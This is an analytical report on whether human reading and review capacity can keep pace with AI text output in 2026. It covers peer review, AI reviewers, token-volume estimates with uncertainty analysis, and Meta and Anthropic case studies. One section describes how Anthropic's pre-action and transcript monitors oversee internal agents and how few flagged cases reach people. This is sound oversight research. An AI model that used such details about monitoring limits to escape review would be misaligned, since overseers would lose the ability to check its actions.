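Paying people to review, or making it part of their job, can increase the time they spend on it, but scientific journals depend mostly on volunteers. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. If both changes cover about the same period, the number of accepted invitations hardly changed and did not keep up with demand. For every 100 invitations sent at the start, reviewers accepted 43, and by the end they accepted at least 44 out of more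 than 200.

Achim's economic model shows how the supply of volunteer reviewers could shrink. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the journal's editor sees only a submission's scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor decides how closely reviewers should examine the submission. Reviewers then choose how much time to give, based on how much they expect that time to contribute to science and what else they could do with it.

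When research takes a lot of work to produce, its scope is a useful sign of quality because weaker researchers find ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes imitation easier. Editors can respond by demanding even greater scope, but larger projects take longer to review. If they instead treat strong and weak work more alike, they send reviewers more weak papers. Either way, each hour of review establishes less knowledge, so reviewers offer fewer hours, which further reduces the total knowledge that review establishes.

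In the model, this happens only after research becomes easy enough to produce. Past that point, reviewer time and verified knowledge stop growing and may decline, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could observe quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce either one. The number of researchers is fixed, so the decline comes from weaker signs of quality rather than more submissions.

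Achim's result depends on the assumptions that reviewers care about the scientific value of what they review, that a review of very broad work would need unlimited time to establish anything useful, and that editors can see a work's scope without effort. He does not estimate where the threshold lies or whether any field has reached it.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Achim cites a study in which papers written with AI help were less likely to be published when their writing was more sophisticated, while other papers showed the opposite pattern. Better writing was no longer a sign of better work in the AI-assisted papers. The model fits code review less well, because companies can require employees to review code and colleagues often know each other's abilities. In the study by He et al., reviewers did more reviewing as output rose.

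### Can AI systems do some of the reviewing?

AI reviewers can already find real problems in scientific papers. Kim and colleagues asked 45 scientists to judge whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, important and supported with enough evidence. The journals' human reviewers wrote some of the criticisms, and agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest.

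GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of all three, compared with 48.2 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models scored about the same as the best-rated humans. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human had raised.

The comparison favours the AI reviewers in one respect, because Kim and colleagues limited them to five criticisms per paper. They averaged 4.2, while human reviewers, who had no limit, averaged 8.8. If the combined score is the share of criticisms that pass all three tests, an AI review of average length at GPT-5.2's rate would contain about 2.5 good criticisms, and a human review of average length at the best reviewers' rate would contain 4.2.

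The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans. They misunderstood the usual methods of specialised fields, lost track of material across long papers and exaggerated minor problems. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of humans, so adding AI reviewers finds fewer new problems than adding people. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should assist human reviewers, not replace them.

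Newer models may be better reviewers, but someone still has to check their reviews. The scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms, or about 9.5 minutes on each. At that rate, checking the 4.2 criticisms in an average AI review takes about 40 minutes, slightly longer than the 37 minutes it takes to read the paper's main text. AI review saves human time only if people can trust some of it without checking, or if it helps them find the parts of a long text that need attention.

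Human reviewers are not fully reliable either. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. In both experiments, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted.

### An upper limit for expert review

An illustrative ceiling takes 30 million reviewers who each spend two hours a day on AI output, roughly two sessions of the length that Smart Bear recommends. At ordinary reading speed, they could cover:

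30 million × 2 hours × 19,000 tokens ≈ 1.1 trillion tokens a day

At code-inspection speed, they could cover:

30 million × 2 hours × 4,000 tokens = 0.24 trillion tokens a day

Using JetBrains' count of 20.8 million developers instead of 30 million lowers the second figure from 0.24 trillion to 0.17 trillion, and using SlashData's 36.5 million raises it to 0.29 trillion. If 30 million developers review only on weekdays, the average is also 0.17 trillion. These differences are small compared with the nearly fivefold gap between reading and inspecting.

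The ceiling assumes far more review than developers do now. The median reviewer at He and colleagues' company commented on about three pull requests a month. At 61 lines each, that is less than half an hour of careful inspection a month, although these reviewers also approved other changes without comment. Two hours of review a day would take a quarter of an eight-hour day, and few employers have asked their developers to spend that long checking AI output.

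## What fraction of AI output could be read, and how sure is the answer?

In mid-2026, the world's literate adults could have read everything AI systems wrote if each had spent about 38 minutes a day on it. Thirty million reviewers reading for two hours a day could have read about 1.7 percent of it. Both results depend on the same estimate of AI output and could be wrong by a factor of about three.

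### The central estimate

The floor of 605 trillion processed tokens a day and the middle output share of 11 percent give:

605 trillion × 0.11 ≈ 67 trillion output tokens a day

That is as much text as 500 million books of 100,000 words each. Divided equally among 5.5 billion literate adults, it comes to about 12,100 tokens, or 9,100 words, per person, which would take 38 minutes to read. If the output share is 5 percent, the reading time falls to 17 minutes, about as long as Americans spend reading for pleasure. If the share is 25 percent, it rises to 87 minutes.

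The table gives the fraction of AI output that each of four groups could read, with the reviewers shown at two reading speeds. The specialists are the roughly 10,000 people assumed to examine AI models for a living, and here they read for six hours a day.

| Readers | Capacity, trillion tokens a day | 5% output (30 trillion) | 11% output (67 trillion) | 25% output (151 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
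| 5.5 billion literate adults, 16 hours | 1,670 | 55 | 25 | 11 |
| 5.5 billion literate adults, 1 hour | 105 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 30 million reviewers, 2 hours, reading | 1.1 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.0075 |
| 30 million reviewers, 2 hours, inspecting code | 0.24 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 specialists, 6 hours | 0.0011 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.000008 |

The world's adults could read all the output in an hour a day at the two lower output shares, but not at 25 percent. Neither group of experts could come close in any column. In the middle case, the reviewers could read each day what AI produces in about 25 minutes, and the specialists what it produces in about a second and a half.

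If each person read for two hours a day, reading all the AI output in the middle case would take 1.75 billion people, almost a third of all literate adults. Inspecting it as carefully as developers inspect code would take 8.3 billion, roughly the number of people alive.

If output makes up 1.5 percent of tokens, the low case from OpenRouter's data, there are only 9 trillion output tokens a day. Each adult could then read their share in about five minutes. The reviewers could read an eighth of this output but inspect less than 3 percent of it.

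Thompson projected that AI output would pass all human speech and writing, or 176 trillion tokens a day, in June 2026. The middle estimate is only 38 percent of that, and even the 25 percent output share that Thompson assumes gives just 151 trillion. At that share, AI output would reach 176 trillion if the world total were 704 trillion processed tokens a day, which is 99 trillion above the floor. The companies missing from the floor could plausibly make up the difference. At an 11 percent share, the world total would have to be 1,600 trillion.

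### Visible output

Perhaps a quarter to a half of what the models write is visible to people. In the middle case, that is 17 to 33 trillion tokens a day. In the low case, about a third is visible, or 3 trillion tokens a day.

| Readers | Low case (3 trillion) | Middle case, a quarter visible (17 trillion) | Middle case, half visible (33 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 billion literate adults, 16 hours | 550 | 100 | 50 |
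| 5.5 billion literate adults, 1 hour | 35 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 30 million reviewers, 2 hours, reading | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 specialists, 6 hours | 0.0004 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |

The two middle-case columns probably overstate how much text people see. Google claims that its search engine delivers AI to more people than any other product, and its AI summaries have 2.5 billion users a month. If that many people used AI every day, 33 trillion visible tokens would come to 13,000 per person, or 42 minutes of reading. Someone who glances at a search summary and asks a chatbot two questions sees far less. Seventeen trillion tokens would still take each person 21 minutes to read, while 3 trillion would take about four minutes, which is easier to believe.

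Heavy users and businesses raise the average, so this check doesn't rule out the middle case. But it suggests that the output share is below 11 percent, or that more of the output than estimated is media, reasoning or messages to other software. Either way, the world's adults could read the visible text more easily than the middle columns suggest.

This helps reviewers less, because an agent's code may need checking even if it never appears in a conversation. The first table is therefore a better guide to their work than the second.

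### How far off could the estimate be?

Each input has a range that should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. The ranges are given as factors because the formula multiplies and divides its inputs. For example, a range of ×/÷2 around one hour runs from 30 minutes to two hours.

| Input | Central value | Factor | Range | Squared logarithm | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
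| Processed tokens a day | 605 trillion | ×/÷1.5 | 403 to 908 trillion | 0.16 | 12% |
| Output share | 11% | ×/÷2.2 | 5 to 24% | 0.62 | 47% |
| Reading time | 1 hour | ×/÷2 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0.48 | 36% |
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | ×/÷1.3 | 183 to 309 words a minute | 0.07 | 5% |

These ranges are judgements. Brysbaert's studies give some basis for the range of reading speeds, but nobody has measured how long the world's adults would be willing to read AI text. The range for processed tokens reflects doubts about China's total on one side and the missing companies on the other. Thompson warns that his Chinese figures are less certain than his American ones, because many of the Chinese ones come from user counts and market research.

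Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the errors can be combined like ordinary independent errors, by adding their squares:

√(0.16 + 0.62 + 0.48 + 0.07) ≈ 1.16, and e^1.16 ≈ 3.2

The readable fraction is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. It would be off by a factor of 8.6, the product of the four inputs' uncertainty factors, only if all four inputs were at the edges of their ranges and all shifted the result in the same direction.

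If the world's adults each read for an hour a day, they could probably read all AI output, but this is uncertain. The 90 percent range for the fraction they could read is 0.5 to 5. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, there is about a 74 percent chance that the true value is above 1.

The reviewers could read an estimated 0.5 to 5.4 percent of AI output, or at most about one token in 18. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of almost 60 for them to be able to read everything, so the conclusion that they can't is much more certain than the conclusion that the world's adults can.

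Some of the ranges could reasonably be wider. If many literate adults read at 150 words a minute, the range for speed should be closer to ×/÷1.6 than ×/÷1.3. But that change raises the combined factor only from 3.2 to 3.4, because the errors are squared before they are added, so the largest ones make up most of the total. For the same reason, uncertainty about the number of developers makes little difference to the reviewers' result.

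The errors in processed tokens and output share are probably linked. When a provider counts cached tokens, its reported total is larger and output is a smaller share of it, so multiplying the total by the share cancels part of the error. If the correlation between the two errors were −0.5, the combined factor would fall from 3.2 to 2.7.

If we fix reading time at one hour, the remaining uncertainty in how much people could read is a factor of 2.5. The wider range applies when we also have to estimate how long people would be willing to read.

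### Choosing the readers

The choice of readers changes the answer far more than any of these errors. All literate adults reading for 16 hours could read about 1.5 million times as much as 10,000 specialists reading for six. Nearly all of that difference comes from the number of people, since the 5.5 billion literate adults outnumber the specialists 550,000 to one.

This gap comes from counting two different groups of readers, so better data would not narrow it. A figure for the readable fraction means very little unless the group is stated. Counting the billions shows whether there is enough human attention for every page to get one reader. Counting only the specialists is more useful for judging how much text could be looked at by people trained to spot dangerous behaviour in a model.

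The answer also depends on what counts as reading. If reviewers inspect code instead of reading it at ordinary speed, the fraction they could read falls almost fivefold, a larger change than the combined error.

### Errors in one direction

A symmetrical range describes some of the errors poorly. The 605 trillion figure leaves out several large providers, so the true total is probably larger, and the readable fraction lower, than in the table.

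An omission would not have to be enormous to change the answer for adults reading an hour a day. In the middle case, they could no longer read everything if processed tokens passed 950 trillion a day, 57 percent above the floor of 605 trillion. If the missing providers added 200 trillion, the fraction adults could read would fall from 1.6 to about 1.2. A higher output share could also change the answer. At 605 trillion processed tokens, an hour a day would not be enough if output made up more than 17 percent of them.

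Images and video have the opposite effect, because they leave less text to read. If half of the 67 trillion output tokens were media, only about 33 trillion would be text, and adults reading for an hour a day could read three times that much.

Most of the errors in estimating how much people can read, such as assuming that every adult reads as fast as a university student, make the fraction too high. If two people had to read every page, as with a second opinion, the fraction would halve.

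These errors partly offset one another but need not cancel exactly. The figures also describe June 2026, when token totals were growing quickly.

### What would companies have to publish?

The most useful number a company could publish would be its output token count, because that would remove the uncertainty about both its processed tokens and its output share. The table shows how much of the combined error would remain if one input were known exactly and the others stayed as uncertain as they are now.

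| What becomes known | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Nothing | ×/÷3.2 |
| Reading speed | ×/÷3.1 |
| Processed tokens | ×/÷3.0 |
| Reading time | ×/÷2.5 |
| Output share | ×/÷2.3 |
| Output tokens | ×/÷2.1 |

Another count of processed tokens, however precise, would hardly make the answer more certain, although it is the figure companies publish most often. A better estimate of reading speed, which researchers have measured for more than a century, would help even less.

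Companies should already know how many of their tokens are output, because providers that sell access to their models usually charge different prices for input and output. Google and ByteDance account for 285 trillion of the 605 trillion tokens in the floor, so one figure from each would show how much of nearly half the floor is output. These figures would be most useful if they separated text from media. If they also divided the text into reasoning, tool calls and answers shown to people, they would replace the guess about visible output.

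The Chinese state bodies could make the answer more certain by saying whether their totals include cached tokens and media. TechNode says only that the 500 trillion figure measures "aggregate model processing activity", which could include both.

Statistical agencies that already ask people to keep time diaries could measure reading time by adding a question about how long they spent reading text from an AI system. Companies could collect the other missing figure, the number of hours their employees spend checking AI output.

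Researchers who study how AI companies use AI in their own work have asked for similar data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose metrics for how much of their AI research companies have automated and whether people's ability to oversee it is keeping pace. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that almost all the evidence on this automation comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Token counts have the same weakness, since a company can publish whichever total it likes and stop at any time.

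### Meta's leaderboard

Figures for a single company avoid some of these problems, because the number of possible readers is known. In April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported on "Claudeonomics", a leaderboard a Meta employee had built to rank colleagues by token use and named after Anthropic's Claude models. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), the leaderboard covered more than 85,000 employees, who used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Gergely gives The Information's figure as 60.2 trillion.

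Thompson lists these as Claude tokens, but Munis does not say that they all came from Claude, and the name alone doesn't prove it. The total is almost certainly a count of processed tokens. Users could earn the title "Cache Wizard", which suggests that cached tokens counted too.

Meta's employees therefore used about 2 trillion tokens a day, or 24 million each. Only the output share of those tokens was new text. Munis notes that software engineers generally use the most tokens, so Cursor's output share of 0.6 percent, counting cached tokens in the total, is probably a better guide than the 11 percent used for the whole world.

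The table shows how many full-time readers Meta would need to read it all. A full-time reader here reads 152,000 tokens a day, which takes eight hours at ordinary speed, with no breaks or weekends off.

| Output share | Output tokens per employee per day | Full-time readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, as for the 800 developers | 47,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.6%, as for Cursor | 142,000 | 79,000 |
| 1.5%, as estimated for OpenRouter | 354,000 | 198,000 |
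| 11%, middle estimate for the world | 2.6 million | 1.45 million |

At Cursor's share, reading everything would be a full-time job for 93 percent of Meta's workforce. If people instead inspected the text for two hours a day, at the speed used for code, Meta would need about 1.5 million of them.

A few people account for a lot of the total. Meta's highest-ranked user used 281 billion tokens, almost 400 times the average for all employees. If 0.6 percent of those tokens were output, reading that output would take 370 full-time readers. Munis reports that the top user on OpenAI's leaderboard used 210 billion tokens in one week in March, more than three times as many per day as Meta's leader.

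Some of this text was probably never worth reading. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*, some employees left agents running for hours to raise their token counts. Fortune (2026) links the practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. The competition also makes Meta's total a poor guide to how much AI other companies use.

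But unneeded text can still cause trouble if it includes code that people put into use. Developers quoted by Gergely called the leaders' work throwaway, and one said careless AI-generated code appeared to have caused some service failures.

The employee took the leaderboard down two days after the news broke. Meta also has an official dashboard for engineers, but its totals are not public.

Google's comparable figure for its own developer tools was more than 3 trillion tokens a day by June 2026. If output made up the same share as at Cursor, 18 billion of those tokens would be new text, enough to occupy almost 120,000 full-time readers.

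### Anthropic's agents

Anthropic's published figures on its own use of AI count agents and their decisions, not tokens, so the agents' output has to be estimated. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

If 30,000 agents wrote without stopping, they would produce 293 billion tokens a day, which would take 1.9 million full-time readers to read. This upper limit assumes a speed of 113 tokens a second, the average CAICT measured for typical foreign models that month. Real agents write much less because they spend a lot of time waiting for a program to run or a search to finish.

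The number of decisions gives a more realistic estimate. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August, or about 32 million a day. The average output per request on OpenRouter was 400 tokens in late 2025. If each decision is one step of an agent's work and the agent writes that many tokens per step, the agents would write about 13 billion tokens a day, enough to occupy 85,000 full-time readers.

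At that rate, each agent takes a step every 80 seconds and writes an average of 5 tokens a second. A person reads 5.3 tokens a second, so Anthropic would need about one person reading for each agent at all times, with three shifts covering the day.

This estimate could easily be too low. Agents that reason at length may write several times as much per step. A reader may also need the tools' output to judge whether a step made sense. In the earlier example of an agent fixing a bug, the tools returned 1,600 tokens for every 400 the agent wrote, so reading both would take five times as many people. But the billion decisions may include some made by agents on other platforms, in which case the 30,000 wrote less than estimated.

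Anthropic's workforce can be estimated from its share prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives revenue of 33 billion dollars for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206 percent from a year earlier, so revenue in the same months of 2025 was about 2.5 billion. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives 4.59 billion for all of 2025, which leaves about 2.1 billion for the last quarter. Revenue over the latest 12 months was about 35 billion dollars. Dividing that by the reported 6.6 million dollars of revenue per employee gives about 5,300 employees.

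The company thus had between five and six agents running for each employee. If all 5,300 employees did nothing but read for eight hours a day, they could read about 6 percent of the estimated 13 billion tokens.

Anthropic relies on software for most of this work. According to Mint, one monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system checks transcripts of the agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of the most serious to people.

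Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000. Together with the 100,000 flagged each week, this implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people receive one in every 1 to 2 million through this route. An average transcript would then contain only two to five decisions, which is very short for an agent's work. A "transcript" may therefore be a piece of a longer session, or the system may cover more than the billion decisions.

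Three people together could read 50 transcripts in a week, even if each transcript contained 40,000 tokens. The total would be 2 million tokens, or about 105 hours of reading.

Employees also see agents' work in other ways, especially when they review code. The Decoder, describing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that human code review is now the bottleneck at the company. This may be partly because there is much more code to review. According to the prospectus, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who spent half an hour a day reviewing one colleague's code in 2024 would now need 22.5 hours to review that colleague's daily code at the same speed.

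## How fast is that fraction shrinking?

The readable fraction is probably halving about every six months. Reading capacity hardly changes from year to year, so nearly all of the decline comes from growth in AI output. Companies publish totals of processed tokens rather than output, and those totals have probably grown faster than output because agents keep sending the same text back to the models.

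### Halving time and doubling time

Suppose AI output doubles every D months and reading capacity doubles every C months. After t months, output is 2^(t/D) times its starting level and capacity is 2^(t/C) times. The readable fraction has therefore changed by a factor of 2^(t/C − t/D). It halves when that exponent reaches −1, which gives the halving time H:

1/H = 1/D − 1/C

The world's literacy rate rose from 86 to 88 percent in nine years, or about 0.3 percent a year. If the adult population also grows by 1 percent a year, the number of literate adults doubles in about 55 years. With AI output doubling every 6 months, the fraction of it they could read would halve every 6.1 months.

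The number of developers grows by 6 to 10 percent a year, doubling in 7 to 12 years, but the fraction they could read would still halve every 6.3 to 6.4 months. For both groups, the halving time is almost the same as the doubling time of AI output.

People could also read for longer, but that would only delay the decline. If everyone doubled their reading time, the fraction would double, then fall back to its original level after one halving time. For comparison, the share of available media that American households consumed took about 13 years to halve.

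### How fast are processed tokens growing?

Google's company-wide total rose from 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025 to 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, when Pichai announced the new figure at a developer conference, according to Spider's Web's *Google pokazał swoją potęgę. "Nigdy nie sądziłem, że powiem biliard"* (2026). The doubling time is the number of months divided by the number of doublings:

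12 / log₂(3,200 / 480) ≈ 4.4 months

Use of Google's APIs has grown more slowly. It rose from just over 10 billion tokens a minute in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* to nearly 32 billion three quarters later, doubling every 5.4 months on average. Growth may have been slower in the latest quarter. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion, which would make the rise to 32 billion 45 percent, but Rijo reports that Alphabet put the increase at 40 percent. At that quarterly rate, API use doubles every 6.2 months.

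China's total rose from 30 trillion tokens a day in June 2025 to about 500 trillion a year later, doubling every 3.0 months on average. The two figures come from different counts, but CAICT's own comparison with December gives almost the same growth rate.

Another Chinese count gives much slower growth. According to ITHome's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至 6 月日均词元调用量超 175 万亿* (2026), the research institute CCID put daily use in June 2026 at more than 175 trillion tokens. Compared with the NDA's earlier figures, that would mean a doubling time of 4.7 months over the year and 7.4 months since the end of 2025. CCID may be continuing the NDA's series, since a rise from 140 trillion in March to 175 trillion in June would not be unusual.

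However, ByteDance reported more than 180 trillion tokens a day for Doubao alone that month, so CCID's count probably leaves out a lot. Doubao's total roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is closer to CAICT's rate. If CCID's count were right, adding Google's 105 trillion would give about 280 trillion processed tokens a day instead of 605 trillion.

OpenRouter has also grown quickly, with volume rising 11.1-fold in the year to April 2026, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) gives about 180 trillion tokens for Chinese and American models together in the last week of November. This appears to be OpenRouter data, because EconoTimes reports that Chinese models led for the 31st week in a row, which is consistent with the 13th week that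 Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reported for OpenRouter in July.

If so, the platform was handling about three times as many tokens as in the summer. But use of Chinese models had jumped 49 percent in a single week, so that week may not be typical.

| Series | Period | Growth | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, whole company | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7-fold | 4.4 |
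| Google, APIs | Q4 2025 to Q3 2026 | 3.2-fold | 5.4 |
| ByteDance, Doubao | January to June 2026 | 3-fold | 3.6 |
| China, NDA then CAICT | June 2025 to June 2026 | 17-fold | 3.0 |
| China, NDA then CCID | June 2025 to June 2026 | 5.8-fold | 4.7 |
| OpenRouter | April 2025 to April 2026 | 11.1-fold | 3.5 |

Google's company-wide total is the best starting point for a worldwide estimate because it covers many kinds of use and Google reported both the first and last figures in the series.

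### Correcting for the output share

Output grows more slowly than processed tokens when the output share falls:

growth in output = growth in processed tokens × (new output share / old output share)

Suppose models took in 10 input tokens for every output token in May 2025 and 19 a year later. The output share then fell from 1/11 to 1/20, or from 9 to 5 percent. Google's 6.7-fold rise in processed tokens becomes a 3.7-fold rise in output:

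6.7 × (1/20) / (1/11) ≈ 3.7

The correction lengthens the doubling time from 4.4 months to 6.4 months. The same correction gives a doubling time of 8.7 months for Google's APIs and, by CAICT's count, 3.8 months for China.

The rise from 10 to 19 input tokens per output token is an assumption, and the true change could be smaller or larger. In the data that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, the ratio rose from about 10 to 15 over roughly two years. At that pace, the doubling time for Google would be 4.9 months.

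But agents have become much more common since that study ended. In the six months after early February 2026, agents' token use on OpenRouter grew 14-fold and people's grew 2.8-fold, so the platform's total grew about 8.5-fold. If output is 0.6 percent of agents' tokens and 6 percent of people's, then output grew only 3.9-fold and fell from 3.2 to 1.5 percent of the platform's tokens. That is a steeper fall in six months than the example assumes for a year.

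The ratio of input to output tokens also varies widely between tools. In *input output ratio*, Tunguz reports that people who work with AI guessed about 20 input tokens for every output token. When he tested Google's command-line tool in 2025, he found an average of 300 and a maximum of 4,000. A modest shift towards such tools could therefore change the world's output share a lot. If the output share had fallen from 11 to 1.5 percent in one year, Google would have produced slightly less output than before, despite a 6.7-fold increase in total tokens.

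Longer reasoning has the opposite effect. Thompson says that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Between April 2025 and August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's business customers doubled their output tokens about every four months, while the typical business doubled its output tokens only once in the whole period.

Text may be growing more slowly than the corrected figures suggest, because some of the growth in tokens could come from media. Google said in mid-2026 that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40 percent since May. Video takes so many tokens that even a small increase could account for a noticeable part of the growth in Google's token count.

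A halving time of 6.4 months is therefore a middle estimate. Values of four or nine months are also plausible.

### Did Google's growth slow in 2025?

In October 2025, when Google announced 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, Tunguz argued that growth in its token count might be slowing. The monthly total had risen by 250 trillion tokens each month between the May and July announcements, but by only 107 trillion each month between July and October.

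Tunguz suggested four possible causes. Google might have limited free users to save money, or run short of data centre capacity. The mix of internal and external use might have changed. Better algorithms or caching might have reduced the number of tokens Google needed to process.

The slowdown may partly reflect how the figures are dated. Thompson quotes Pichai as saying in October that Google had reached 1.3 quadrillion "this summer", so the rise from 980 trillion may have taken less than three months. If it took two, Google added 160 trillion a month.

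Growth then picked up again. From October 2025 to May 2026, Google's monthly total rose by an average of 271 trillion tokens each month, slightly more than in the spring of 2025. But the total was much larger by then, so a similar increase was a smaller percentage, and the doubling time was 5.4 months, compared with about two months between May and July 2025.

Percentage growth has slowed over the longer term too. Google's total rose about 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and 6.7-fold in the year after. The time the fraction takes to halve depends on percentage growth, so it has lengthened even though Google is adding more tokens each month than ever.

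### Testing the forecasts

Thompson expected AI output to pass his human total of 176 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. At 605 trillion processed tokens a day, output would have to make up 29 percent of them to match the human total, not far above the 25 percent he assumes.

The forecast clearly fails at lower output shares, though the crossing would still come fairly soon. If output doubles every 6.4 months, it reaches 176 trillion in March 2027 from a starting share of 11 percent, in October 2027 from 5 percent, and in September 2028 from the low case of 1.5 percent.

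Thompson also projected 600 trillion output tokens a day by the end of 2026. Output could reach that level if the share was 25 percent in June and output doubled every three months, the fastest rate in the table. With an 11 percent share and a doubling time of 6.4 months, output would be about 128 trillion tokens a day. His tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, and Google's processed tokens have not doubled that fast since May 2025.

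China Telecom's research institute forecasts growth up to 2030. According to The Standard (2026), it expects China to use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026 and more than 35 quintillion in 2030, "a compound annual growth rate of nearly 12-fold". These numbers do not fit together. A rise from 100 quadrillion to 35 quintillion is 350-fold over four years:

350^(1/4) ≈ 4.3

That is growth of 4.3-fold a year, or doubling every 5.7 months. Growth of 12-fold a year would produce about 2,000 quintillion tokens in 2030, roughly 60 times the forecast. The 4.3-fold rate is also close to the growth implied by the institute's figure for 2026, 100 quadrillion tokens, which is 4.7 times the NDA's total for 2025.

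The institute expects demand for computing power to grow nearly tenfold a year for the next two to three years, according to 聯合新聞網. If the number of tokens grew only 4.3-fold a year, the computing power needed per token would have to more than double annually. That could happen if customers moved to much larger models, but the cost of generating a token has been falling.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth. Its *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) forecasts a 24-fold rise between 2026 and 2030, to 120 quadrillion tokens a month. That means growing 2.2-fold a year, or doubling every 10.5 months.

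Goldman's forecast seems to start far too low. Dividing its 2030 figure of 120 quadrillion tokens a month by its 24-fold growth gives 5 quadrillion a month for the whole world in 2026, or 164 trillion a day. ByteDance alone reported more than that in June. Growth at Google's recent rate from 605 trillion tokens a day would reach Goldman's 2030 level by mid-2027. China Telecom's 2030 forecast for China alone is about 24 times Goldman's forecast for the world.

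Different counting methods may explain some of the gap. Goldman's analysts simulated agents at work and added up their tokens, according to cnyes' *高盛看多AI智能體浪潮 點名輝達、微軟、亞馬遜9大贏家* (2026). Their coding agent takes in 6.27 million tokens a day and writes 820,000, so output is 12 percent of the total. That share is close to Cursor's 9 percent excluding cached tokens and far above its 0.6 percent including them, so the simulation may leave out much of the repeated context that providers count.

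Goldman's growth rate could be useful even if its totals are too low. According to cnyes, Goldman also expects that by 2040 businesses will have widely adopted agents and demand will be 55 times the 2026 level. Token use would double only every 8.4 years between 2030 and 2040, about as fast as the number of developers has been growing. If output remained the same share of token use, the fraction of it that developers could read would fall little further, but it would already be very low.

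### What could slow the growth?

Chips are already in short supply. Goldman Sachs predicted in May 2026 that the shortage would last another 12 to 18 months, because a new chip factory can take three years to build. At about the same time, Pichai said demand for Google's AI services was "meaningfully exceeding available supply", according to The New Indian Express' *Google to spend $190 billion on AI infrastructure as demand outpaces supply*.

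Electricity could become a longer-lasting limit. Goldman Sachs cites estimates that American data centres will be short of 45 gigawatts of power by 2028.

China's computing capacity has grown much more slowly than its reported token use. Xinhua reports that capacity for AI rose 177 percent, or 2.8-fold, in the year to June 2026. If token use rose 17-fold over the same period, each unit of capacity was handling six times as many tokens. Busier data centres can explain only a little of that increase. Facilities were running at 71.4 percent of capacity in June, so full use would add at most 40 percent to their output.

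More efficient models and caching could explain much of the rest, since reusing cached input takes far less computing power than generating new text. CCID's lower count would require only about twice as many tokens per unit of capacity, which is easier to believe.

AI use in China has so far kept growing despite higher prices. The average price roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, while daily use nearly quadrupled between December and June. Prices rose partly because customers changed what they buy. According to UDN's *大陸AI大模型服務 揮別價格戰* (2026), businesses moved to flagship models that use several times as much computing power as the lightweight models behind the earlier price war.

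If the higher prices and the higher use applied to the same tokens, spending would have risen almost eightfold in about half a year. Customers could not keep increasing their spending that fast for long, so tokens would have to get cheaper for use to keep growing at this rate.

Sacra reports that some developers are already moving easier tasks to cheaper open models as "tokenmaxxing" gives way to getting more value for each dollar. This doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of text, because a cheaper model can write just as much. Shorter answers would reduce it. Caching lowers the cost of input but doesn't reduce output, and the savings may allow agents to take more steps.

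### What could speed it up?

The cost of computing a token is falling by 60 to 70 percent a year, according to Goldman Sachs. A company with a constant budget could process 2.5 to 3.3 times as many tokens each year as the year before, which is a doubling every seven to nine months.

Google is also spending more. In May 2026, it planned to spend 180 to 190 billion dollars on capital expenditure that year, roughly twice as much as in 2025. If its computing budget also doubled, it could generate five to seven times as many tokens, given falling costs, which is about the growth it reported. This comparison is rough, since new equipment takes time to install and Google also uses it to train models. But it suggests that Google could keep up its recent growth as long as spending keeps doubling and costs keep falling.

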